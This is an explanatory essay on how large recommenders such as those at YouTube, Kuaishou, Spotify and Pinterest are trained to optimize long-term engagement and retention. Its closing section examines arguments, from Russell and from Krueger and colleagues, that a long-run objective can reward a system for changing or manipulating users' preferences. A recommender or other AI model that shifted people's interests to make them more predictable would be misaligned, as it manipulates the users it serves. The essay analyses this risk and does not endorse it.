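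For each logged choice, REINFORCE changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

change in θ ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy shows video a to a user in state s, and R is the return that followed. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that video more likely. A video becomes much more likely in that state if hours of watching followed it, and only slightly more likely if little watching did. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making one video more likely makes others less likely.

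A click model would credit the video only with its own click, while REINFORCE also credits it with what the user watched in the following hours. Much of that viewing had nothing to do with the video, but over a very large number of users the unrelated viewing should roughly cancel out, leaving the video's own effect.

#### Correcting for who chose the data

REINFORCE assumes that the policy in training also chose the actions in the data. A game-playing program can meet this condition by playing against itself millions of times. Chen and colleagues point out that a recommender can't, because it has to show a recommendation to a real person to find out how they respond. YouTube's logs came from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders that worked quite differently.

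They illustrate the problem with a simulation of ten items in which choosing item i gives a reward of i. The best policy always chooses item 10. The old recommender, which produced the log, favoured the worst items and chose item i with probability (11 − i)/55. Without correction, REINFORCE learns to choose each item with probability proportional to its reward multiplied by its share of the log, which gives item i a probability of i(11 − i)/220.

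| Item | Reward | Share of the log | Learned without correction | Learned with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | about 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 14.5% | 10.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | about 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% | about 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | about 100% |

Without correction, the best item appears no more often than the worst. The average reward rises from 4.0 under the old recommender to 5.5, the same as choosing at random among the ten items.

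The correction multiplies each training example by the weight π(a | s)/β(a | s), where π is the probability that the new policy chooses the item and β is the probability that the old recommenders chose it. Suppose the new policy currently gives each item a 10% chance. An example with item 10 has a weight of 0.1 ÷ (1/55) = 5.5, and one with item 1 has a weight of 0.1 ÷ (10/55) = 0.55. In 550 log entries, item 10 appears about 10 times and item 1 about 100 times, so each has a total weight of about 55. The bias in the log cancels out, and training moves the policy towards always choosing item 10.

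YouTube couldn't look up β because some of the other recommenders were outside the team's control and some always made the same choice in the same situation. Instead, the team trained a second output of the network to estimate β, the probability that the whole mixture of recommenders would show each video to a given user. They prevented this output from influencing the network's representation of the user.

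#### What the correction leaves out

A full correction must also account for later recommendations, because they affect the return and the old recommenders made them too. An exact weight would multiply the ratios for all those later choices and adjust for how often the new policy would bring users into each state. Over ten steps, a ratio of 2 at each step gives a product of 1,024, while a ratio of one half gives about 0.001. With weights that vary this much, a few examples would dominate training.

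The YouTube team kept only the ratio for the current choice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that this biases the estimate, because it corrects for the choice of the current video but not for the later choices that produced the return. The policy therefore learns what tends to follow a video when the old recommenders make the later choices, rather than when the new policy does. This limits how well the system can learn sequences of recommendations that the old recommenders seldom made.

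The team also capped each weight at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the policy may overfit to a few logged choices that happened to precede high rewards. Rawat points out that reweighting can't help with videos the old recommenders never showed, because the log contains no responses to them.

#### From one video to a page of videos

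The correction so far finds the single best video, but YouTube shows many at once. Chen and colleagues make two assumptions to keep the problem manageable: that a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that a video's return doesn't depend on the others shown. They also treat the page as K independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. A video with probability π then has a 1 − (1 − π)^K chance of appearing. Training for that chance multiplies each update by

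K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K at 16, the multiplier is about 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, 7.4 for one at 5%, and 0.6 for one at 20%. At 20%, the video already has a 97% chance of appearing on the page, so raising its probability further would gain little. The small multiplier leaves room for other good videos.

In a second simulation, the system could show two of ten items. One item had a reward of 10, another had a reward of 9, and the other eight had a reward of 1. Under the ordinary correction, the policy put nearly all its probability on the best item and gave the second-best hardly more than the poor ones. With the multiplier, it kept a substantial share on the second-best.

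#### What the live tests measured

YouTube tested the changes one after another on real users:

| Change | Effect against the system before the change |
|---|---|
| Training with data from 5% of users who received partly random recommendations | watch time +0.07% |
| Adding the weight π/β | no significant change in watch time; videos viewed +0.53% |
| Adding the multiplier with K = 16 | watch time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |

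With the weight π/β, the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos nearly tripled. This matches the first simulation. Without the correction, videos kept appearing partly because earlier systems had shown them often. Chen and colleagues also took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. The evidence for this is thin, because people watched more videos in about the same total time, which could also mean they gave up on more of them.

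These tests don't show whether a longer horizon helped. The tested system and its comparison always used the same reward function, so both had a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Rawat observes that no experiment in the paper varied the discount factor, and that the items shown never change the simulated users. The measured gains come from using logs better and filling a page better, which would also help a myopic system.

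### SlateQ

Ie and colleagues at Google and YouTube took a different approach with SlateQ, which learns the value Q of showing a slate and then shows a slate with a high value. This is difficult because there are too many possible slates for a service to try each one even once for every type of user, and the service has only tens of milliseconds to choose one.

SlateQ avoids the problem by learning values for single items:

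Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from slate A. Q̄(s, i) is the expected return if they do, including engagement at later visits. Picking nothing always counts as one of the items.

Suppose a service can show a user two videos. The user's chance of picking each option is proportional to its appeal, which is 3 for a sensational clip, 1 for a documentary and 1 for picking nothing. Picking a clip leads to 5 minutes of watching over the evening, picking a documentary leads to 20, and picking nothing leads to 0.

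| Slate | Chance that the user picks something | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two clips | 86% | 4.3 |
| One clip and one documentary | 80% | 7.0 |
| Two documentaries | 67% | 13.3 |

A service that maximized clicks would show two clips, but SlateQ would leave clips out because one on the page would draw the user away from the documentary. SlateQ can therefore steer what people watch by limiting their choices, without changing their tastes.

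The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the user picks at most one item from each slate. Ie and colleagues consider this accurate for YouTube because people watch one video at a time and a return to the page counts as a new choice. The second is that the user's engagement and next state depend only on the item picked. This is less plausible, because someone who scrolls past ten alarming thumbnails without clicking may still come away in a different mood, and SlateQ does not model that effect. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that unclicked items can arouse curiosity but treat the assumption as a reasonable simplification.

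#### How the values reach back in time

During training, SlateQ looks at pairs of consecutive visits. For a video that the user picked at the first visit, the training target is

engagement with the video + γ × (expected value of the slate shown at the next visit)

The second term comes from the network's current estimates. In the two-topic example with γ at 0.9, B is worth 9 once its click rate has reached 0.9. One step earlier, when the rate is 0.8, the target is 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9. Repeated training carries the values back one step at a time until showing B to a newcomer is worth 7.2. The system can learn each step from pairs of visits by different users, so it never has to observe the whole path in one user.

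Ie and colleagues compare two versions of this procedure. Q-learning assumes the system will show the best available slate at the next visit. SARSA uses the slate the system actually showed, so it learns the value of the existing policy. A service that then favours high-value items, collects new data and retrains can improve its policy round by round.

#### A simulated audience with changing interests

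The team first tested SlateQ on simulated users who chose documents from 20 topics according to their interests. Fourteen topics had mostly low-quality documents and six had mostly high-quality ones. Users could see a document's topic in advance but not its quality. Each session had a time budget, which good documents used up more slowly. Reading about a topic usually strengthened a user's existing interest in it and, on average, made users like it slightly more. A recommender could therefore gain by steering users towards the better topics, even if they read less at first.

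In the simulation, a random recommender produced 159.2 units of engagement per session and a myopic one 166.3. SARSA produced between 168.4 and 172.1, depending on how it assembled slates, and the best version of Q-learning produced 174.6. The long-run methods recommended higher-quality documents, and sessions lasted longer as a result. The paper's stated aim was to study how the methods "learn to influence user interests". That influence was harmless here because the researchers designed the simulation so that higher-quality documents kept users reading. The simulation doesn't separate the gain due to changed interests from the gain due to better documents.

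They also tried a standard method that learned a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible combinations of topics. It scored 164.2 and took about six times as long to train. SARSA scored 170.7 in the same test.

#### The test on YouTube's home page

For three weeks, YouTube used SARSA on its home page for a small share of users. Its existing ranker combined several predictions, one of which was the user's immediate engagement with a video. The team replaced only that prediction, using the video's long-term value instead. They discounted future engagement by elapsed time instead of by visit. If the discount factor were 0.9 per day, engagement on a visit twelve hours later would count for 95% of its full value, and engagement a week later for 48%.

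Users in the test group consistently had more engagement time per session than users who got the existing ranker, and the difference was statistically significant. This is better evidence for the value of looking ahead than the REINFORCE tests are, because the new model had the same network structure and inputs as the old one and differed mainly in what the team trained it to predict. However, the paper gives the size of the gain only in a chart and doesn't disclose the discount factor or the number of days after which the team stopped counting rewards.

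### Actor-critic methods and whole sessions

Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. The actor is a policy, as in REINFORCE, and the critic is a model that estimates values, as in SlateQ. After each step, the critic compares what happened with what it expected:

surprise = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

The actor makes the chosen action more likely if the surprise is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the two-topic example with γ at 0.9, suppose the critic values the starting state at 5.0 and the state after one B video at 7.7. Even if the user ignores that first video, the surprise is 0 + 0.9 × 7.7 − 5.0, or about 1.9, so the actor will show B more often.

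Lin and colleagues report that an actor-critic method had a hit ratio of 14.8% on purchase data from Amazon's beauty category, against 9.3% for the best supervised method in the comparison. A hit ratio measures how often the recommended list contains an item the user went on to choose. It is useful for judging predictions but is a weak measure of delayed rewards.

Rawat describes an actor-critic system at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that tracks newly listed products instead of users. Its state records how often each product has appeared and sold, and the method adds a long-run score to the usual click forecast. In a one-week test in 2021, page views of new products were 8.67% higher, and the value of their sales 18.03% higher, than with ranking by click forecasts. Each step lasted a day and the discount factor γ was 0.5, so a sale a week later counted for less than 1% of its value.

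*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, July 2026) revisits the ratios that YouTube left out. The researchers, who work for the Russian social media company VK, used a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. Their reward was 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the fraction of the track the user heard. They treated each unbroken run of recommended tracks as a session and set γ to 0.9.

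For each recommendation, they multiplied the ratios π/β for that choice and the next nine. A recommendation then earns more credit if the old system followed it with tracks that the new policy would also have chosen. Otherwise, the listening that followed counts for less, because it is poor evidence of what the new policy would achieve.

They couldn't test the policy on listeners, so they estimated its return from the log with a method that combines reweighted rewards with a model of how users respond:

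| Training method | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next track the user liked or finished | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 0.6130 |
| REINFORCE, ratio for the current choice only | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, up to 10 ratios | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, up to 15 ratios | 0.6295 |

Extending the correction from one ratio to ten raised the estimate by just under 1%, a small gain to infer from offline data. A second method, which used only reweighting, estimated the best policy's return at 1.47, compared with the 0.59 that the old system earned in the same data. Matveev and colleagues attribute the gap partly to errors in estimating the old system's choices.

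They also capped the weights at 0.5, so a run of choices that is five times as likely under the new policy as under the old one gets the same weight as a run that is half as likely. The correction can still reduce the influence of choices that the new policy would avoid, but it can no longer boost rare choices the way it boosted item 10 in YouTube's simulation.

### Learned values and planning at run time

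Both YouTube systems serve requests without searching through possible futures. The REINFORCE system updates its summary of the user, looks up the videos that match it best, and returns the most probable ones along with a few sampled from the rest. SlateQ calculates each candidate's appeal and long-term value, multiplies the two, and sorts the results. A click model does much the same computation. The systems' only foresight at serving time is in their learned values and probabilities, which training adjusted to reflect engagement at later visits.

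For a new user in the two-topic example with γ at 0.9, a fully trained system would store a value of 7.22 for showing B now and 7.00 for showing A once and B afterwards. It would then show B, because that value is larger. The value alone doesn't show whether the user's interest in B will grow, since a topic with a steady click rate of about 0.72 would have the same value.

A planner such as AlphaGo works through sequences of moves before choosing one. A system that relies on stored values can behave identically to a planner as long as users behave as they did in training. If the user's interest in B stopped growing and stayed at 0.3, a planner with an updated model of the user would switch to A at the next request. The system with stored values would keep showing B until retraining lowered B's stored value of 7.22.

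Facebook's system for deciding whether to send a notification works similarly, according to Rawat. It learns one value for sending and another for dropping the notification, and the difference between them sets the probability of sending. If the value for sending is 0.4 higher, the probability is about 60%. A controller then adjusts the threshold to keep the total number of notifications steady.

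The REINFORCE system contains something that resembles a model of the user. Chen and colleagues call the network that updates the user's state a model of the state transition, because it takes the current state and a video and returns the next state. In principle, someone could run it on a sequence of hypothetical recommendations, but YouTube ran it only on past events, and it did not predict how the user would respond.

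Two reasons to avoid planning are speed and the difficulty of simulating people. Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of users unworkable, and Rawat explains why errors in a learned model matter more the further ahead it predicts. If each simulated step multiplies an earlier error by 1.2, the error is more than four times as large after eight steps. A model that predicts well on average can also be poor for choosing actions. In one robot-control benchmark that Rawat cites, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the reward earned by planning with it was as low as 0.07.

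Matveev and colleagues nevertheless added search at serving time. Their system samples several possible continuations of a session, each up to eight tracks long. A second model predicts whether the listener would like each track and how much of it they would hear. The system recommends the first track of the continuation with the highest predicted return, then repeats the process for the next track. This is planning in the ordinary sense, since the system compares possible futures using a model of the listener.

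The more continuations the system sampled, the higher the predicted return. The researchers used the same listener model to choose the tracks and to score the results, so the paper doesn't claim that real listeners would be better served. But search also helped a system trained only to predict the next track a user would like or finish, and that system then slightly outscored the one trained with REINFORCE. A recommender can therefore acquire a long horizon after training, and someone who examined only its training objective would wrongly classify it as myopic.

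## How far ahead deployed recommenders optimize

Nearly all public evidence about what large recommenders optimize comes from papers by the companies' own engineers. YouTube's REINFORCE system looked only hours ahead, but other papers describe live systems that optimize for outcomes days or weeks away. A company can get there by three routes:

- Engineers can put the later outcome into the learning algorithm as a long return. Facebook, Kuaishou and Spotify did this.
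- They can train the model to predict something that happens soon and tends to precede continued use, such as a user going back to a saved picture. Pinterest does this.
- They can leave the training objective alone, test many versions of the system on live users, and keep the versions that raise retention, meaning whether and how soon users come back.

### Facebook's notifications

An early public case is Facebook's system for deciding whether to send or drop a notification. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the open-source reinforcement-learning platform of the same name, which Facebook built for its own products. Facebook had previously filtered notifications with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much like a feed score. That sum did not account for effects that appear long after a notification, and it credited notifications with visits that would have happened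 anyway.

The replacement treats the notifications waiting for one person as a sequence of decisions. Its reward counts the person's activity and interactions on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification. Suppose a heavy user taps 30% of notifications but opens the app six times a day whether or not they receive any. An occasional user taps only 15%, but a notification raises their visits from 0.3 a day to 0.5. A click model would notify the heavy user first, while a system that compares the long-run value of sending a notification with that of dropping it would favour the occasional user.

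Gauci and colleagues report significant gains in activity and interactions but give no figures, and they don't disclose the discount factor or the size of the test. Their chart shows the new system performing as well as the old one at first, then better as Facebook retrained it each day on responses to its own choices. Facebook also trained a version for people who manage pages, using several weeks of records to capture responses that took longer to appear.

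The platform includes a tool that checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. It trains a model to predict the user's next state, then hides one input at a time to see which ones matter. If none do, the problem has no sequence to exploit, and reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary prediction score, as Rawat notes. Gauci and colleagues report that the tool caught many badly formulated problems, so some Facebook teams had evidently tried to use reinforcement learning on problems that didn't suit it.

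### Kuaishou's return times

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a Kuaishou system trained directly on retention to minimize the time between a user's visits. Each time someone reopens the app, the penalty is the time since their last visit. RLUR sums these penalties over future sessions, with a discount factor γ of 0.95 per session and no discounting within a session.

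A gap fourteen sessions later therefore counts for about half as much as the next one. The horizon in calendar time depends on how often the user opens the app. Fourteen sessions take a week for someone who opens it twice a day and four weeks for someone who opens it every other day.

RLUR selects videos indirectly. Eight other models predict the user's responses, such as watch time, likes, comments and visits to the creator's page. At each request, RLUR chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. It can weight comments heavily for one person and watch time for another if those choices have tended to precede quicker returns to the app.

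Return times are noisy because people also come back for reasons unrelated to the videos. The team divides each return time by its predicted value, so that an unusually quick return counts as a success even for someone who seldom visits. It also trains separate policies for very active and less active users. Because return times become known only hours or days later, RLUR also optimizes immediate watch time and interactions, which get the same weight in training as retention.

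Cai and colleagues tested different horizons in a simulator built from a public dataset of short-video logs. When a simplified version of RLUR minimized only the time until the next visit, simulated users came back after 2.00 days on average. When the same version used a discount factor γ of 0.9, they came back after 1.96 days. The full system, which also handles noise and delay, reduced the average to 1.89 days, so those additions helped more than looking further ahead did.

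In the live test, Kuaishou compared RLUR with an automated search for good ranking weights. RLUR's advantage grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply over the next 20 and then levelled off. The paper doesn't explain the jump. By then, users were opening the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, which is 800,000 people on a service with 400 million daily users. The test doesn't show whether the long horizon caused this gain, because RLUR also chose the weights differently from the search method. Kuaishou has since fully launched RLUR.

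### Spotify's sixty-day count

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe podcast recommendations with a fixed horizon of 60 days and no discounting, so a listen in the eighth week counts as much as one tomorrow. Their premise is that people stay with an audio service because they form habits around particular shows. For a show the user has never tried, the score is

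score = P(listen) × (1 + expected number of later days on which the user returns to the show)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and, after trying it, would return on one later day. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history show and would return on five later days. Multiplying the chance of a first listen by the total number of listening days gives the interview show a score of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the history show 0.06 × 6 = 0.36. Ranking only by the chance of a first listen would put the interview show first.

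Spotify estimated the number of return days with ordinary regression on people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier. Maystre and colleagues derive the score from the value equation of reinforcement learning, but the system's learning is supervised. It doesn't learn by trial and error, and it doesn't pass values back from step to step the way SlateQ does. Its horizon is one of the longest disclosed for any deployed recommender.

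They tracked one show at a time because a single recommendation has a tiny effect on months of listening, which makes that effect hard to measure. They compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In their offline experiments, tracking individual shows cut the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with generic methods. But the score ignores side effects, such as a new podcast displacing one the user already enjoys.

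Spotify ran two live tests. In the first, each user saw a home-screen banner promoting one show from a short list of Spotify exclusives that editors had hand-picked. The competing methods chose different shows for 63% of users. Among those users, the 60-day method led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes with the promoted show over the following 60 days. The second test lasted nine weeks and changed the ranking of a whole row of podcasts. In week eight, people in the test group spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts.

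The two figures differ so much mainly because the 81% refers to one promoted show among the people whose recommendation could change, while the 1.7% refers to all podcast listening in the app. The 1.7% is the better guide to the method's effect for Spotify.

A 60-day count also takes 60 days to collect, which is a problem for new shows. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) addresses this for Spotify podcasts with a bandit that learns from partial feedback as it comes in.

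### Signals that stand in for later use

Maystre and colleagues point out that recommender companies use substitute signals, just as medical trials often measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take too long. Pinterest, where people save pictures called Pins to personal collections, has published two detailed examples.

In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) made the model that ranks related Pins also predict the probability that a user will save a Pin and then go back to it. A return counts if the user sees the saved Pin again in their collection on the same day or taps on it within a week. This prediction has 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save in the ranking score, so a Pin that someone saves and revisits is worth 2.27 saves.

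The team chose a week because returns to saved Pins drop off quickly. People tapped on 4.7% of saved Pins on the day they saved them and 0.5% on the fifth day afterwards. Users who returned to a Pin sooner were also active on more days in the following month, though the researchers acknowledge that returning sooner may be a result of being more active rather than a cause.

The change increased saves for topics that people like to look at again, such as beauty and architecture, and reduced them for finance, health and quotations. Health Pins get many saves but few return visits, perhaps because someone who has memorized an exercise doesn't need to look at it again. The change could therefore reduce health saves without anyone at Pinterest deciding that health mattered less.

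Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched for substitute signals more systematically. They took users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks and looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in activity. About 4% of these users were then active at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Given a pair of users, only one of whom became a regular, a model trained on one day of behaviour could identify that user about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

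Depth predicted the change better than volume did. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole", were good signs. Skimming many topics looked good in raw counts, but it became a bad sign once the researchers allowed for how many Pins the person had seen. From these results they built three training signals:

- a reward for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with nearer ones counting for more;
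- a penalty for Pins that people open and leave almost at once;
- a reward for engaging with a Pin unlike the user's established interests.

Pinterest trains ordinary prediction models on these signals. The link to retention rests on a chain of correlations, from deeper actions to longer sessions to faster returns. Someone planning a wedding would browse deeply, stay long and come back soon regardless of what Pinterest recommended. The live tests are stronger evidence because they compare randomly assigned groups.

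| System | What training counts | Horizon | Live test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | activity and interactions, minus a cost per notification | undisclosed | size and length undisclosed | gain, no figure |
| Kuaishou | gaps between visits, plus immediate engagement | γ = 0.95 per session | over 100 days, number of users undisclosed | app opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
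| Spotify podcast row | days on which a user returns to a show | 60 days | 9 weeks | podcast minutes +1.7% |
| Pinterest revisits | saving a Pin and going back to it | 7 days | 2 months, about 12 million users per group | active users +0.1% |
| Pinterest session reward | later saves, downloads and screenshots | rest of the session | 3 to 4 weeks, 1.5% of traffic | sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |

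### A/B tests as a selection process

The tests in this table also shape the systems, because a company keeps the versions that win. Suppose a service trains a plain click model, tries forty changes to it every quarter, and keeps those that raise the share of users still active a month later. The model is never trained on retention, but after a few years the system's inputs, weights and thresholds are the ones that survived a retention test. The company is optimizing for the long run, but slowly, because each test determines little more than whether to keep one change.

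Pinterest trained its recommender to avoid quick exits, which take a second or less, but used measurements over weeks to decide which version of the penalty to keep. The first version counted any visit to a Pin shorter than one second as a quick exit if the user took no further action. Engagement on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among less regular users, and people did less elsewhere in the app. Wang and colleagues kept the one-second limit for regular users and cut it to half a second for the others. In a second test lasting a month, the trend in daily and weekly users was positive for both groups.

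Some companies partly automate the choice of ranking weights. Pinterest uses search software to find weights that hold immediate engagement steady while improving measures related to retention. The method Kuaishou used as its baseline draws many sets of weights at random, keeps the best performers and draws the next batch near them. Cai and colleagues say such searches are widespread in the industry.

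Choosing changes by their effect on retention requires a very large number of users. Suppose half the users in each group are active in a given week. With 12 million users per group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 0.02 percentage points, so a relative gain of 0.1% (0.05 points) can be distinguished from chance. With 1 million per group, the typical chance difference is 0.07 points, which is larger than the gain itself. Companies therefore also judge changes by more sensitive measures that tend to move with retention. Pinterest uses the number of sessions in which the user does something meaningful, such as saving a Pin or running a search.

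The length of the test limits how far ahead this process can optimize. At Spotify, the benefit of the 60-day method kept growing for weeks, and early measurements would have badly underestimated it. A company that ends its tests after two weeks selects for effects that appear within two weeks, even if its managers care about the next five years.

### Reinforcement learning with a short horizon

The Chinese shopping site Taobao suggests searches on its home page before the user types anything. In *AIGQ*, Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a large language model that writes these suggestions. They trained it first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. The reward for each suggestion combines a click probability from Taobao's existing ranking model with checks on the suggestion's wording and length. Another reward covers the list's format and penalizes near-duplicates.

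The training system can calculate all of this as soon as the model has written the list, before any user sees it, so the only future steps that matter in training are the rest of the list. Reinforcement learning is useful here because a list is a sequence of words, and the system has to work out which words contributed to the result. Maystre and colleagues describe older research that uses reinforcement learning in a similar way to fill a page one item at a time, without optimizing for the user's next visit.

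In a 30-day live test, Taobao's system raised the click rate on suggestions by 7.4% and orders attributed to them by 10.3%. Seven-day retention also rose, by 3.7%, although the reward did not include retention. Better suggestions may have given people more reason to return, so a rise in retention can't show that a system was optimizing for it.

Matveev and colleagues make a similar point about OneRec and OxygenREC, two recent systems that generate recommendations with one large model. They argue that reinforcement learning in these systems aligns the model's output with an existing ranker's scores and doesn't optimize long-term reward. In OneRec-Think, a related system, reinforcement learning mostly improves the model's reasoning about the user's next interaction.

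Even recommenders that count later rewards may not optimize far ahead. Maystre and colleagues cite a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 per recommendation, so a reward five recommendations later counts for 1% of its value. In a product feed with a factor of 0.9, it counts for 59%. If a user scrolls past an item every few seconds, rewards more than a few minutes away count for almost nothing in either system.

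### How common is long-horizon training?

Wang and colleagues open their paper by saying that recommenders have moved in the past few years from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention, but they offer this as background and don't survey the industry. Maystre and colleagues wrote that companies almost always train on short-term measures, and in July 2026 Matveev and colleagues still described immediate feedback such as clicks as the typical target.

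Narayanan also describes the large platforms' recommenders as built around engagement prediction, with weights and adjustments that engineers set by hand. An engineer who worked on music recommendations at a large technology company describes a similar system, in which a modest neural network with many handmade inputs produced forecasts for a formula written by data scientists. Staff A/B tested every change. But the engineer says the company maximized account retention, not total engagement. This is one person's recollection of one company, but it shows how a hand-adjusted prediction model and a long-run objective can coexist.

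Part of the disagreement is about what counts as long-term optimization. Pinterest's revisit model adds one more prediction to a weighted sum, with a weight that engineers tuned. It fits Narayanan's description exactly, and its designers present it as a way to optimize long-term retention. If the learning algorithm itself must maximize long-term returns, there are only a handful of public cases, and Facebook's system only decided whether to send notifications. Counting systems that use substitute signals for retention adds Pinterest and probably many others. Counting systems selected by A/B test adds most large services, since such tests are standard practice and companies want users to come back.

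Researchers sometimes disagree about how far ahead a system optimizes. Jiang and colleagues at Pinterest wrote in 2025 that they knew of no reinforcement-learning method at their scale that explicitly targeted return visits to saved content while solving the problems of attribution and scale. They list Kuaishou's RLUR among methods that improve engagement within a session, although it trains on the time between sessions.

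Published papers don't reliably show how common each route is, because companies choose what to release. Retention systems may be underrepresented because firms keep their best ones secret, or overrepresented because routine click models give engineers little to publish. Companies also rarely publish failed attempts. Published gains are probably too high as well, because if a company tests a hundred useless changes at the usual 5% significance level, about two or three will look like improvements by luck.

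Test results also may not hold after a full launch. Pinterest's home-feed tests covered 1.5% of traffic, and once everyone gets the new ranking, creators may adapt to it and other teams may retune their models around it. Papers that do describe a full launch, such as Kuaishou's, don't report how long the system stayed in use.

X's published code is limited evidence of how far ahead its recommender optimizes. The score in the code is myopic, but the code doesn't show why X lowered the weight of a reply. The formula would look the same if X had picked the new weight because it kept more people coming back.

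## Why a long-run objective can reward changing the user

The best-known version of the claim that recommenders learn to change people comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks can do better by changing people's preferences than by showing them what they already like, because the change makes their clicks more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these algorithms.

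zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes this passage and asks whether anyone can back it up. Russell himself offers little evidence. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that the algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective", and cites a 2019 Wired article that he co-wrote. In his BBC Reith Lectures, as quoted by the New Statesman (2021), he said that users with extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes a more modest point. People's preferences change with experience, so a machine may gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy, as propaganda does.

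### The argument step by step

Russell's claim needs four premises:

1. Training rewards the recommender for clicks over a long period, not only for a click on the next post.
2. The posts a user sees now affect what the user will click on later.
3. Some of these changes raise the number of clicks the recommender can get.
4. Training is powerful enough to find the recommendations that cause such changes.

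If all four are true, training favours a recommender that changes its users, even if nobody at the company intended it.

A recommender can get more clicks from predictable users because it shows them fewer posts they don't want. Suppose a reader wants politics on half of all days and sport on the other half, and clicks on 60% of the posts that suit the day and on none of the others. A recommender that can't predict which topic the reader wants that day gets clicks on 30% of its posts. If the same reader came to want politics every day, it could show only politics and get clicks on 60%, even though the reader would be no more likely to click on a suitable post than before. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

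*Human Compatible* defines the objective as the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, so it is easy to miss that Russell's argument requires an objective measured over a long period. A myopic ranker also maximizes click probability, but it isn't rewarded for changing the user. The argument therefore applies to systems with the "long-term objective" in his later essay, and few companies have described such systems.

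How long the period must be depends on what the change costs. A post that changes the user usually gets fewer clicks now than the best available post would. If the change lasts, showing it pays when

cost < gain × n

Showing a post that loses clicks now can increase total discounted clicks if it makes the user more likely to click on later posts. It does so when the clicks lost are fewer than the rise in the chance of a click on each later post multiplied by n, the number of later posts that count. With a discount factor γ per post, n equals γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 when γ is 0, 9 when γ is 0.9 and 999 when γ is 0.999. For a post that loses 0.3 clicks and adds one percentage point to every later click chance, n must be more than 30, which requires a γ above about 0.97.

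zdgroff doubts that the gain is large enough. Changing people is hard, the post argues, so any benefit would disappear in the noise and in the much bigger gains from showing people what they already want to click on. A commenter, reallyeli, suggests a simpler explanation for extreme feeds, which is that extreme posts get clicks straight away. An algorithm would then show them even if they changed nobody. The commenter proposes a test in which the algorithm chooses between a post that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarizes those who do. Choosing the less popular post would suggest that the algorithm gains from the polarization.

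Creators may also change what they post. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A feed can therefore become more extreme even if no recommender has learned to make its users more extreme.

### Incentives that training can hide

A system can have an incentive without learning to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the difference between having an incentive and acting on it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. If a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the recommender gets better at predicting or because its user base becomes more predictable. The user base may become more predictable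 because users' interests change or because unpredictable users leave.

Such shifts can be desirable. A collision-warning system changes its own data when it works, because drivers brake and the collisions don't happen.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In the earlier two-topic example, the incentive to build up interest in topic B is present for every recommender, but hidden from the myopic one and revealed to the one trained on the return.

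A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because training hides it, because the task is too hard, or by chance. To tell these causes apart, the researchers built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals. In both, the learner can improve its later results by changing its own future inputs, and it passes if it doesn't do so.

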